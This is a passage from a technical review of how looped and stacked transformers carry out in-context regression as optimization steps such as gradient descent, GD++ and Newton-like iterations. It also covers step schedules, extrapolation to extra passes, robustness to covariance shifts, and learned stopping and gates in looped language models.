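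This is the basis for the claim that stacks can fail under exponentially small shifts. The shift is small in Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves. Here, a tiny share of prompts moves a long way, and the loss on those prompts is enormous. The theorem doesn't imply that a stack fails when every prompt changes slightly. It also concerns only one minimizer for one specially built distribution. Training a stack on eigenvalues spread over the whole range would leave no such gap.

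Loops cannot memorize covariances in this way, and Gatmiry and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee for restricted loops. The guarantee requires training data in which every direction has, with some minimum probability, a variance close to $M$. A shared step much above $2/M$ would make the error on those prompts grow in every pass and raise the loss above what a step of $1/M$ achieves, so the best shared matrix cannot be that large. The loop therefore converges on any test prompt with eigenvalues somewhat below $M$, whatever the prompt's distribution.

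But this robustness takes many loops. The proof bounds the test loss by the larger of a chosen target and $d(1-1/\kappa)^L$, although the theorem states the smaller of two such terms. For $d=10$ and $\kappa=100$, bringing the second term down to 0.01 takes about 690 loops. The abstract describes looped models as both expressive and robust, but the two results are about different models. The one that needs only order $\log\kappa$ loops rewrites its activations freely, while the robustness theorem covers models with fixed inputs, which need order $\kappa$ loops.

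The experiments test a milder shift than the theorem covers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained on two, five or nine evenly spaced covariance scales between 1 and 8, then moved the test scales away from them by up to 0.5. Loops were more robust than stacks in all three cases, and their advantage was largest with only two training scales. That fits the idea that stacks specialize in the covariances they were trained on.

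A further theorem shows that if the loss changes in the same direction at every layer, for every possible covariance, then all layers must share the same matrix. The theorem depends on including covariances of every size. On a bounded range, unequal steps that all stay below $2/M$ also reduce the error at every layer. In a loop, the loss can rise at every layer instead of falling, since an overly large step makes it grow without limit.

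### Do trained layers match Newton iterations?

The strongest evidence that ordinary transformer layers do more than one gradient step comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. They compared a trained transformer with gradient descent and with an iterative form of Newton's method. With $S=XX^\top$, this method improves an approximate inverse $M_k$ by

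$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_k\sum_i y_ix_i .$$

Multiplying out shows that $I-SM_{k+1}=(I-SM_k)^2$, so each iteration squares the error. After $k$ iterations, the initial error matrix is raised to the power $2^k$, whereas $k$ gradient steps raise it only to the power $k$.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and eight attention heads per layer. They trained it from scratch on noiseless prompts with 20 dimensions and up to 40 examples. To get a prediction after each layer, they froze the model and trained a new linear readout for that layer. They then looked for the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors across the prompt were closest in direction to the layer's errors. They also compared the linear functions that the predictions implied.

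From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient steps needed to match the model grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps. The last few layers are uninformative for this comparison because both the model and Newton's method had already reached the least-squares solution.

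Fu and colleagues repeated the test on ill-conditioned prompts. Half the eigenvalues of the input covariance were 100 and half were 1, with new random eigenvectors in every prompt, so the weights could not store a useful inverse of the covariance. The trained model still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, so a 12-layer model that took one plain gradient step per layer would perform far worse.

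This is convincing evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found the same linear pattern with BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, and they claim only that the model approximates some second-order method. Conjugate gradient and limited-memory BFGS, which need less computation, converged more slowly than the transformer. The separately trained readouts add some uncertainty because they show what a linear map can extract from a layer, which the model may not use as a running estimate.

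GD++ would produce a similar pattern, since it also needs only order $\log\kappa$ layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues offer their convergence theorem as a plausible explanation for the Newton-like behaviour. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues accept that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method by implicitly approximating the inverse, and take this as support for their own claim. The remaining disagreement is largely about terminology, because GD++ takes a gradient step in each layer, but on inputs that earlier layers have changed, and converges like a second-order method.

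Even the figure of three iterations per layer depends on the method chosen for comparison. Three Newton iterations raise the error matrix to the eighth power, while a linear attention layer can at most triple the degree of its activations. A layer could still match them, because Newton's polynomials make poor use of their high degree. Fu and colleagues start from $M_0=\alpha S$, and $k$ iterations then remove most of the error only for eigenvalues above roughly $M\,2^{-k/2}$. Three more iterations lower this limit by a factor of 2.8, whereas a GD++ layer can reduce a large condition number by a factor of up to 6.75. A GD++ layer could therefore match more than three of these iterations before the final phase of fast convergence. Starting from a multiple of the identity instead of $S$ would make each Newton iteration about twice as effective in that earlier phase, so the same transformer layers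 would match only half as many.

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, consider a family of such iterations. Each iteration of the order-$r$ method raises the error matrix to the power $r$, and Newton's method is the case $r=2$. Three Newton iterations are therefore exactly equivalent to one iteration of order eight, and the layers of Fu and colleagues' model fit both descriptions equally well.

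Giannou and colleagues also show that two linear attention layers, each with two heads and a width of $4d$, can perform one Newton iteration for matrix inversion. For logistic regression, where labels are classes instead of numbers, they build a transformer with linear attention and ReLU layers that follows Newton's method on a regularized loss. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, its depth grows only like $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but its width grows like $1/\varepsilon^8$. Halving the error multiplies the width by 256, so the construction shows what is possible but is not a realistic model of a trained network.

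Their experiments make a literal match with Newton's method less likely. On logistic regression, transformers with few layers reached a lower loss than Newton's method did after the same number of steps. Newton's method starts slowly, but training can avoid this by fitting the first layers to the training prompts. Similarly, the best two-layer GD++ schedule above differs from the recipe that narrows the spectrum.

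### Layers that respond to noise or store gradients

GD++ uses only part of what a linear attention layer can do. Vladymyrov and colleagues study layers whose weight matrices are diagonal, with one value for all the $x$ rows and another for the $y$ row. Whatever the number of heads, four numbers then describe everything such a layer does:

| Information moves | Effect |
|---|---|
| from $x$ to $x$ | changes the inputs, as in GD++ |
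| from $x$ to $y$ | takes a gradient step |
| from $y$ to $y$ | rescales the answers and the prediction |
| from $y$ to $x$ | writes gradient information into the inputs |

The third of these lets a layer adapt to label noise. It multiplies every entry of the $y$ row, including the query's, by $1+\omega\sum_i y_i^2$, where $\omega$ is a learned number. If $\omega$ is negative, the prediction shrinks more when the entries are large.

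This is useful because predictions should be smaller when the prompt is noisy. If the hidden vector has standard normal entries and the inputs have covariance $I$, the best estimate on a long prompt is approximately the least-squares solution multiplied by $n/(n+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For $n=100$, $d=10$ and $\sigma^2=25$, this factor is 0.8. Once earlier layers have fitted the examples, the $y$ row contains residuals, whose average square is about 22.5. With $\omega=-1/n^2$, the layer multiplies the prediction by $1-22.5/100$, or 0.775. The same weight leaves the prediction unchanged on a prompt without noise, because the residuals are zero.

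To test whether training makes use of this, Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on prompts with different noise levels. These models outperformed GD++, which did about as well as ridge regression with a single assumed noise level. Models with diagonal weights matched those with full matrices, so the four numbers per layer were enough for this task.

Moving information from $y$ to $x$ gives the model a memory. After such a layer, each example's input contains its answer $y_i$ multiplied by a vector $u$ that depends on the gradient. Later layers update $u$ with new gradients and use it to change the prediction. Vladymyrov and colleagues show that these updates resemble gradient descent with momentum, though only loosely, because the coefficients are matrices that depend on the prompt. *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (Cai and Cao, 2026)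 proves that training can produce momentum in a different setting, where the model writes out its intermediate estimates.

Each layer of a linear transformer still maintains a linear model of the original inputs, however complex these updates become. The layers can improve how they solve a linear regression problem, but they cannot replace it with a nonlinear one. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that no number of layers can make the transformer's outputs follow even the square of a single input coordinate.

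### What a layer count measures

For linear attention, the number of layers limits how much optimization a model can do. If the inputs stay fixed, $L$ layers can perform at most $L$ plain gradient steps. If the inputs change between layers, the limit is a polynomial of degree $(3^L-1)/2$. There is no corresponding minimum, because layers can also be used for preparation. Published constructions of one Newton iteration use 13 layers, two layers or one, depending on the architecture and the design. The polynomial limit doesn't apply to softmax attention with feed-forward networks, because such layers don't compute polynomials.

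The number of steps therefore has to come from measurements inside or across the layers. In linear attention, one can check directly whether the covariance of the $x$ rows changes from layer to layer. If the $x$ rows are hard to locate, the earlier test with rescaled prompts still gives the residual polynomial. A curve that crosses zero more than $L$ times cannot come from $L$ plain gradient steps. The two-layer GD++ example above crosses zero four times, near 1.3, 3.4, 6.6 and 8.9. Finding $L$ or fewer crossings would not show that the model takes only $L$ steps, since a high-degree polynomial can have few real roots.

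## What happens when a loop runs more times than in training, or the data change?

A looped model can run more loops than it did in training without new weights. With a constant step size $\eta$, the remaining share of the error, $(1-\eta\lambda)^L$, keeps shrinking as $L$ grows for every eigenvalue $\lambda$ between 0 and $2/\eta$. An unequal schedule tuned for $L$ layers has no step $L+1$, so the only way to extend it is to restart it.

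Restarting the step schedule reduces the error further if the new round runs to its end. For eigenvalues between 1 and 9, a second round of the two Chebyshev steps, 0.460 and 0.128, lowers the largest remaining error from 0.47 to 0.22. Four Chebyshev steps designed together would lower it to 0.12. Stopping halfway through a round can undo the progress. If the third layer repeats the step of 0.460 and the loop stops there, the error at $\lambda=9$ rises from 0.47 to 1.48.

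Outside the planned range, the two kinds of schedule fail at the same point. The best constant step for this range, 0.2, reduces the error for every eigenvalue below 10. The residual polynomial of the Chebyshev pair is $(\lambda^2-10\lambda+17)/17$, which equals 1 at $\lambda=0$ and again at $\lambda=10$. For any number of Chebyshev steps, the size of the polynomial is symmetric about the middle of the range, so the limit is always $M+m$, the same as for the best constant step. Beyond that limit, the Chebyshev error grows faster. At $\lambda=12$ the factors are:

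| Layers | Constant step | Chebyshev steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 15 | 41 |

Below the range, Chebyshev steps keep their advantage. At $\lambda=0.5$ the pair leaves 0.72 of the error and two constant steps leave 0.81.

### Running a trained loop for longer

Gatmiry and colleagues trained linear-attention loops with only two or five passes, on ten-dimensional prompts with covariance $I$. When they ran these models for more passes, the loss kept falling, even on prompts with a different covariance, where it was higher. They leave the explanation as an open question.

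The eigenvalues of random prompts largely explain why a loop can run for more passes than in training. For isotropic inputs in high dimension, the best constant step is $1/(1+d/n)$ at every depth. This step shrinks the error for all eigenvalues below $2(1+d/n)$. The largest eigenvalue of a typical prompt is $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, which never exceeds this limit, so extra passes don't make the error grow. Because the best step is the same for any number of passes, a loop trained for two passes and run for eight reaches the same loss as a loop trained for eight.

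In ten dimensions the largest eigenvalue varies from prompt to prompt, and the argument is no longer exact. With 20 examples, the best step for two passes is about 0.63, so the iteration diverges on any prompt with an eigenvalue above 3.2. This happens on roughly one prompt in 25, by the usual approximation for random covariance matrices. Because of these prompts, the average loss over all 20-example prompts must eventually rise, even if it falls for the first few extra passes. On prompts with 100 examples, the problem almost disappears.

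Label noise is a more serious limit, and Gatmiry and colleagues did not test it. When there are as many examples as dimensions and the noise has the same variance as the signal, the best step size for two passes is about 0.27, which reduces the loss to 0.64 of its initial value. With the same step size, the loss is 0.67 of its initial value after four passes and 0.82 after eight, because without early stopping the loop fits more of the noise.

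In the model of Bordelon and colleagues, each layer's update contains a factor $1/L$. Someone who doubles the number of passes has to keep the old $L$ in this factor, because recomputing it halves every step and leaves the sum of the step sizes unchanged. In a direction where $\eta\lambda=0.5$, five passes leave 3.1% of the error, ten passes with the same step size leave 0.1%, and ten passes with half the step size leave 5.6%. With the smaller steps, however, the loop remains stable for eigenvalues up to twice as large.

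### Which new covariances a loop can handle

For a preconditioner $A$ and a prompt with covariance $\Sigma'$, each pass multiplies the error by $I-A\Sigma'$. When $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, repeated passes shrink the error to zero if and only if all eigenvalues of $A\Sigma'$ lie between 0 and 2.

Theorem 4.5 of Gatmiry and colleagues is a version of this rule with a safety margin. They consider the best loop for training covariance $\Sigma$ and a new prompt whose covariance satisfies

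$$\zeta\,\Sigma\preceq\Sigma'\preceq(2-\zeta)\,\Sigma$$

for some $\zeta$ between 0 and 1. In every direction, then, the variance of the new examples is between $\zeta$ and $2-\zeta$ times the training variance. For $\Sigma=I$, the squared prediction error is at most

$$(1+2c)^2\,(1+2c-\zeta)^{2L}\,\|x_q\|^2\,\|w_\star\|^2,$$

where $c$ is the earlier bound on the relative distance between the best $A$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$. For very long training prompts $c$ tends to zero, and each pass leaves at most $1-\zeta$ of the error. If the variances change by at most half in either direction, five passes reduce the bound on the squared error to about 0.1% of its starting value. The condition is lopsided. A variance can fall almost to zero at the price of slower convergence, but it must not double.

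The theorem guarantees almost nothing for real prompts, because its bound shrinks with $L$ only if $2c<\zeta$. For ten dimensions, five passes and $\zeta=0.5$, this requires about $2\times10^{37}$ examples in every training prompt. The theorem's condition on the covariance also applies to the examples in each prompt, so prompts from the training distribution can violate it. In high dimension, isotropic prompts satisfy it only with at least 5.8 examples per dimension. Loops trained on shorter prompts still converge because they learn a smaller step, which widens the range of covariances they can handle. With two examples per dimension, the best step is $\tfrac23$, and the limit rises from 2 to 3.

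Bordelon and colleagues reach a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They take a model whose training prompts all had the same covariance $\Sigma$, so that its preconditioner is $\Sigma^{-1}$, and test it on a different covariance $\Sigma'$. With unlimited examples, the loss is

$$\mathrm{tr}\,\Omega'\left[\left(I-\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'\right)^L\right]^\top\Sigma'\left(I-\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'\right)^L,$$

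where $\Omega'$ is the covariance of the hidden vectors in the new prompts. In their tests they rotated $\Sigma$ by increasing angles, and the loss rose with the angle at every depth. They call the trained solution brittle.

Both results follow because the powers of $I-\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$ shrink if the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$ lie between 0 and 2, and otherwise grow or at best stay the same size. The table shows both outcomes for the covariance from the earlier two-example prompt, $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$. Each entry is the share of the initial loss that remains when $w_\star$ points in a random direction. The last column is for a loop trained on randomly rotated covariances, which learns a scalar step of about 0.64 for two passes.

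| Passes | Inverse covariance, rotated by 20° | Inverse covariance, rotated by 45° | Scalar step of 0.64, any rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 7.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 213 | 0.004 |

After a rotation of 20°, the model is no longer exact after one pass, but more passes repair the damage. After 45°, each extra pass makes it worse. The boundary is at about 28°. For two eigenvalues with ratio $\kappa$, the loop converges if the angle $\theta$ satisfies

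$$\sin^2\theta<\frac{\kappa}{2(\kappa-1)^2}.$$

Any rotation short of 90° is safe with $\kappa=2$, but the limit falls to about 4° with $\kappa=100$. The inverse covariance makes the steps very large in directions where the training inputs varied little, and even a slight rotation moves some of the large variance into those directions.

This also explains why Gatmiry and colleagues saw no such failure. A loop trained on $\Sigma=I$ learns no preferred directions, so rotating the covariance doesn't affect it, and it diverges only when variances are too large. Their experiment shows that a loop can generalize to other covariances, but it doesn't test a loop that has learned a strongly uneven preconditioner.

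At least in this linear setting, a loop that diverges because of a rotation can be made to converge at test time by scaling down its preconditioner. After the 45° rotation, the eigenvalues of $\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'$ are about 2.76 and 0.36. Multiplying the preconditioner by 0.6 brings both into the range where the loop converges, though 78% of the error in the slower direction remains after each pass. A stack with unequal layers has no equally simple remedy, because it can amplify errors even at eigenvalues inside its training range.

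### Teaching a nonlinear loop to settle

The linear construction has a built-in fixed point, because another pass changes nothing once all residuals are zero. Its $x$ rows also keep the examples available for as long as the loop runs. An ordinary transformer block can overwrite everything it receives, so training has to make the loop converge to a fixed point.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, developed such a procedure for a single layer of GPT-2 with softmax attention. It has two parts. The first is input injection, which adds the original prompt $P$ to the current state $Y_t$ before every pass:

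$$Y_{t+1}=M(Y_t+P).$$

The second is a loss that averages the prediction error over the last $T$ of $b$ passes instead of using only the final pass. To keep this loss low, the model has to predict accurately on several consecutive passes, which favors a state that stops changing.

On regression prompts with 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples, the error rose soon after the trained number of passes if the loop had no input injection. With injection, the loop could still diverge later if it was trained with too few passes. A model trained with 30 passes stayed at a stable solution when it ran for longer. Yang and colleagues chose $b=20$ and $T=15$ as the setting that avoided divergence with the least compute. Shorter windows gave larger errors, while windows of 20 passes made training unstable without standard safeguards such as gradient clipping.

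The looped model matched a standard 12-layer transformer on this task and came close to least squares, with 0.79 million parameters instead of 9.48 million. It did not save computation, because a single looped layer needed around 20 passes to match a standard model with eight layers. Each pass therefore did much less than a separately trained layer.

The same recipe worked on other kinds of function, with different numbers of passes:

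| Task | Training passes $b$ | Supervised passes $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with 3 of 20 weights nonzero | 20 | 10 |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 70 | 15 |
| Two-layer ReLU networks with 100 hidden units | 12 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the required $b$ measures how difficult a task is for the model. The ReLU networks fit this idea poorly, because they have about 2,100 parameters yet need the fewest passes. On sparse regression, the looped model did better than the standard one, and with fewer than ten examples it also beat the lasso, a standard method for sparse problems. Yang and colleagues also trained both models on nine of ten real datasets at a time and tested them on the remaining one. The looped model was clearly ahead on four of the ten. But both models scored below 50% on three datasets with yes-or-no labels, so these results are weak evidence of useful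 learning on real data.

The loop's final state is stable but not exact. On sparse regression with 40 examples, its error was $6\times10^{-4}$, compared with about $10^{-13}$ for least squares. A loop that took literal gradient steps within its safe range would keep reducing the error towards zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this remaining error and conclude that the model imitates an algorithm only for the input distribution it was trained on.

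Their tests on shifted inputs support that conclusion. After training on covariance $I$, the looped model handled a skewed covariance better than the standard transformer, but it did worse when all inputs were three times as large. A loop with a fixed step size would show a similar pattern. It can handle uneven eigenvalues if none is too large for the step size, but tripling the inputs multiplies every eigenvalue by nine and pushes most of them past that limit. The match is only suggestive, since a softmax model could fail on larger inputs for other reasons.

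### Choosing the number of passes during training

In regression, the loop can run longer while the prompt stays the same size. But many algorithmic tasks need more computation as the input grows, so the loop has to handle both longer inputs and more passes than it was trained on. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, using a shared block of three transformer layers with input injection. They trained it on inputs shorter than 20 symbols, with at most 20 passes, and tested it on lengths from 20 to 60.

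The four tasks were binary addition, Dyck-1 (a simple formal language with nested structure), listing the distinct symbols of a sequence in order of appearance, and copying. They compared four ways to set the number of training passes: always 20, equal to the input length $n$, drawn at random from the values within five of $n$, and learned. Each example contributed a loss at only one pass.

In the learned version, a small linear layer takes the average hidden state after every pass and outputs a probability of stopping there. Training draws a stopping pass from these probabilities, computes the loss at that pass, and raises the probability of passes whose loss is lower than usual. A small bonus for randomness keeps the choice from becoming deterministic too soon. At test time the model uses the most probable pass, up to a maximum of 30.

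Kuo and colleagues trained 32 models per method for addition and 18 for each other task. They report accuracy under each method's own stopping rule, and also accuracy when an example counts as correct if any pass up to $n+2$ gives the right answer. A real system could not know in advance which pass that would be. The table gives both accuracies as percentages, with the stopping rule first.

| Task | Always 20 | Input length | Input length ±5 | Learned |
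|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 18 / 34 | 14 / 22 | 30 / 31 | 39 / 45 |
| Dyck-1 | 52 / 85 | 34 / 67 | 85 / 88 | 93 / 98 |
| Distinct symbols | 24 / 66 | 65 / 79 | 69 / 73 | 78 / 83 |
| Copying | 33 / 62 | 44 / 69 | 54 / 56 | 41 / 43 |

The large gaps in the first two columns mean that a model often produces the right answer at some pass, but not at the pass where its rule stops. Part of the gap for "always 20" arises because the rule allows only 20 passes, even for 60 symbols. On addition, the models trained with fixed pass counts were also less stable. Their answers kept changing from one pass to the next, and accuracy was high only in a narrow range of pass counts.

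Random pass counts, which developers of some looped language models also use, made the answers steadier and the results more consistent between training runs. On addition, the standard deviation of the second accuracy measure across runs was 9.9 percentage points when the number of passes equalled the input length, 5.9 with the random window and 2.7 with learned stopping. Randomness did not always raise accuracy. Varying the count around 20, rather than fixing it at 20, reduced the spread from 7.4 to 4.7 points but left average accuracy at 34%.

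Kuo and colleagues also trained a model on the average loss over all passes in the window, a method close to that of Yang and colleagues. This reduced the spread further, to 3.9 points, but lowered accuracy by about three points. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on randomness. Sampling one pass at a time gives the same gradient on average, so both methods favour weights that work at several neighbouring passes. Learning when to stop isn't enough by itself to keep the spread small. A variant modelled on PonderNet, an earlier method that weights the losses at all passes by their stopping probabilities, had a spread of 15.1 points and an average accuracy of 29%, against 45% for learned stopping.

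Copying is the exception to the pattern. On that task, learned stopping produced the most consistent runs, with a spread of 2.7 points, but the lowest accuracy of the four methods by the second measure. A nonlinear loop can settle on a wrong answer as reliably as gradient descent on noiseless regression settles on the right one. Gradient descent cannot fail this way when the examples determine $w_\star$, because its steps vanish only at the correct answer.

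## Do looped language models learn a step size?

In regression, the step size multiplies the gradient of a loss that can be computed from the prompt. No such loss is known for looped language models. Their shared block updates a hidden state by $h_{t+1}=h_t+u(h_t)$. The update $u$ can be measured, but without a known gradient there is no unique way to split it into a step size and a gradient. Studies of language models therefore use "step size" to mean either the length of the update or a learned factor that multiplies it.

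Neither quantity has to follow $\eta$. With a constant $\eta=0.5$, gradient descent in a direction with eigenvalue 1 moves by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 of the initial error in its first three passes. In the earlier softmax loop for classification, $w$ moved by the same amount in every pass while the effective step size grew from 1 to thousands. Updates that shrink from pass to pass are therefore not evidence that the step size is decreasing.

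### A learned gate on every extra pass

Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, put a learned factor directly into the loop. He trained language models with 46 to 110 million parameters on two billion tokens of text, code and mathematics. In the looped versions, each block runs $R$ times before the next block starts. The first pass is that of an ordinary transformer block. Later passes reuse its weights but scale both updates by learned gates:

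$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha_{\text{attn}}\,\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)),\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha_{\text{ff}}\,\mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(x)).$$

FFN is the block's feed-forward network, and Norm rescales its input to a standard size. The gates lie between 0 and 1 and start at 0.5.

A layer could normally offset a smaller gate with larger weights, which makes the gate's value ambiguous in other models. Here the first pass has no gate, so larger weights would strengthen that pass too. The gate therefore measures how strongly an extra pass writes relative to the first.

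Kolokolov compared three training schedules: always two passes, a random number from 1 to 6, and a random number from 2 to 4. Averaging the attention and feed-forward gates in each block of the six-block models gives:

| Block | Always 2 passes | 1 to 6 passes | 2 to 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
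| 5 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

With two fixed passes, the gates in the deep blocks approach 1, so the second pass acts almost like another full layer. When training includes single passes, the individual gates fall to between 0.1 and 0.5. Kolokolov describes them as staying at 0.6 to 0.9 with 2 to 4 passes, which fits the last four blocks, but the first block has low gates under every schedule. The attention gate in block 5 reached its ceiling of 1.00 under both schedules without single passes, so it might have gone higher if the design had allowed it.

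The schedules also lead to different losses when the same weights run for other numbers of passes. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, in nats:

| Training schedule | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 6 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4.956 | 2.919 | 3.011 | 3.140 | 3.749 | – |
| 1 to 6 | 3.001 | 2.932 | 2.918 | 2.916 | 2.921 | 2.932 |
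| 2 to 4 | 4.602 | 2.927 | 2.909 | 2.911 | 2.926 | 2.947 |

The best looped model reaches a loss of 2.909, compared with 2.951 for a plain model with the same six blocks. A plain model with twelve blocks reaches 2.818 and uses less computation than three passes through six blocks. When the model trained with two to four passes is run for eight, its loss is only 0.038 above its best and still slightly lower than the plain six-block model's.

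These results are averages over two random seeds, which agree to within 0.003 at every trained number of passes. Outside that range, the fixed model's seeds diverge, with losses of 4.06 and 3.43 at six passes. The fixed model is also useless after a single pass. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) found the same at a larger scale: when Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a two-pass language model, was run for one pass, its output became degenerate and its performance fell to zero.

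Kolokolov attributes the small gates to the lower bound of the sampled range. A model that sometimes has to predict after one pass must make most of its update in that pass, leaving only small corrections for later ones, whereas a model that is never scored after a single pass can spread the update across several. However, the comparison also lowered the upper bound from 6 to 4, and Kolokolov lists a control with 2 to 6 passes as future work. The upper bound is still an unlikely explanation, because raising the maximum from two passes to four lowered the average gate only from 0.67 to 0.63, while the schedule that included single passes lowered it to 0.33. The three-block models, with one seed each, showed the same ordering, with an average gate of 0.81 for two fixed passes and 0.53 for 1 to 6.

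In regression, a similar schedule would move the gate in the opposite direction. One example is noiseless prompts with $n=d$, where the first step is $\eta$ and the second is $\alpha\eta$, with $\alpha$ at most 1. If every run takes two steps, the best sizes are 1 and $\tfrac13$, so $\alpha=\tfrac13$. If half the runs stop after one step, the best sizes are both $\tfrac12$, so $\alpha$ rises to 1. A first step of 1 achieves nothing on its own, so a one-step answer requires a smaller first step, which leaves more for the second step to do. By contrast, the language models learned a relatively stronger first pass when it might be the only one. This calculation covers just one kind of prompt, but it is a reason not to interpret the gates as gradient step sizes.

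The gates also cannot reveal a step-size schedule, such as larger steps early or late, because all passes from 2 to $R$ share the same pair. The question hardly arises in some large models because they use so few passes. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply each layer of their 20-billion-parameter model only twice, because they found that the marginal benefit of looping was largest at two passes.

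### How far each pass moves the state

Kolokolov also measured the movement itself. The relative step is the length of the update divided by the length of the state before it. If one pass multiplies the state's length by $r$ and turns it through an angle $\varphi$, then

$$(\text{relative step})^2=(r-1)^2+2r\,(1-\cos\varphi).$$

The distinction matters because every sublayer normalizes its input. The growth in length therefore has no effect on what the next sublayer reads, while the turn does. Converting Kolokolov's cosines to angles gives the following typical values:

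| Training schedule | Turn in pass 2 | Turn in pass 6 | Relative step in pass 2 | Relative step in pass 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 11.5° | 4.5° | 0.229 | 0.124 |
| 1 to 6 | 4.7° | 3.1° | 0.104 | 0.071 |
| 2 to 4 | 10.5° | 4.0° | 0.195 | 0.095 |

The steps shrink under every schedule, even though the gates are the same in every extra pass. In the fixed model, growth in length accounts for about a sixth of the squared relative step in pass 2 and more than half in pass 6. The relative step therefore levels off while the direction changes less with each pass.

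This affects how to interpret *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (Prairie, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that trained looped language models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using either a random or a fixed number of passes. The relative step converged only in the models trained with random depth. The paper's explanation is that one set of weights has to predict well at many depths through the same output layer, which discourages the state from drifting. Yang and colleagues had a similar reason for averaging the loss in their regression loops.

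Prairie and colleagues also tested convergence by making every pass use the attention keys and values of the final pass, which is harmless only if the states in different passes are similar enough. The swap raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by at most 0.02 in the models with random depth and by 1.3 to 3.1 in those with fixed depth.

Kolokolov objects that fixed-depth models converge in direction and that the relative step does not show this. His measurements support this for his own models. But Prairie and colleagues found that attention patterns also failed to converge in fixed-depth models, and growth in the state's length cannot explain that if the model normalizes the state before attention. Their models, unlike Kolokolov's, feed the prompt back in at every pass, so both accounts may be right about the networks they describe.

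A looped model's predictions can get worse as its state converges. In one of Kolokolov's fixed-depth runs, the loss rose from 2.92 to 4.06 between passes 2 and 6 while the direction settled. He concludes that the state was approaching a point that the output layer was never trained on. The loop could still be descending some other loss. The regression loop with noisy labels also converges while its predictions get worse, because it descends the error on the examples rather than the error on the query.

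The random-depth models of Prairie and colleagues follow the architecture of *Parcae* (2026), which keeps the state from exploding by constraining the weights that inject the prompt. *Parcae* found that the benefit of extra passes at test time follows a saturating exponential. Gradient descent gives this curve along a single eigenvector, where the squared error is proportional to $(1-\eta\lambda)^{2L}$. Any other iteration that approaches its limit at a constant rate gives the same curve, so the curve is weak evidence for gradient descent. Under the power-law spectrum that Bordelon and colleagues assume, gradient descent would give a power law instead.

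The angle between consecutive updates is more informative. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) measured it in a 12-layer model of GPT-2 size that looped layer 4, layers 5 and 6 as a pair, and layer 7, and ran the other layers once. Within each loop, the updates became much shorter in 5 to 10 passes, and the cosine between consecutive updates settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, an angle of 50 to 60 degrees. The state moved much further between one looped group and the next than in a typical pass within a group.

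Near a minimum, gradient descent with a constant scalar step $\eta$ makes each update $I-\eta H$ times the previous one, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The component that shrinks most slowly comes to dominate, so consecutive updates eventually point the same way, or opposite ways if the step overshoots in that component. A steady angle of 50 to 60 degrees between updates suggests a rotation, which $I-\eta H$ cannot produce because it is symmetric. Momentum could produce one, as could a preconditioner with a skew part like the one Ott found for regression.

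But 10 passes may be too few to reach the limit, and an average over tokens can hide several kinds of movement. Pappone and colleagues also inject random noise into the looped blocks, which could affect the angle. They describe their evidence as observational and limited to one model. They apply their findings in a stopping rule that ends the loop once two successive changes in the update are small. This rule cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds with almost no change in loss, while a rule based on step length alone made the predictions worse at the same threshold.

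### Rewriting the loop as an optimizer

Another approach begins with an optimizer and derives the loop from it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, a different group from the Huang, Wang and Lee of the chain-of-thought result, treat the hidden state $Y$ as a set of weights that each pass updates. A matrix $H$ reads a vector $o=HY$ from the state (some models add a bias), a local objective $f(o)$ scores it, and one step of gradient descent with weight decay gives

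$$Y_{\ell+1}=(I-\eta_\ell\Lambda_\ell)\,Y_\ell-\eta_\ell H^\top f'(o_\ell),$$

where $\Lambda_\ell$ sets the strength of the decay.

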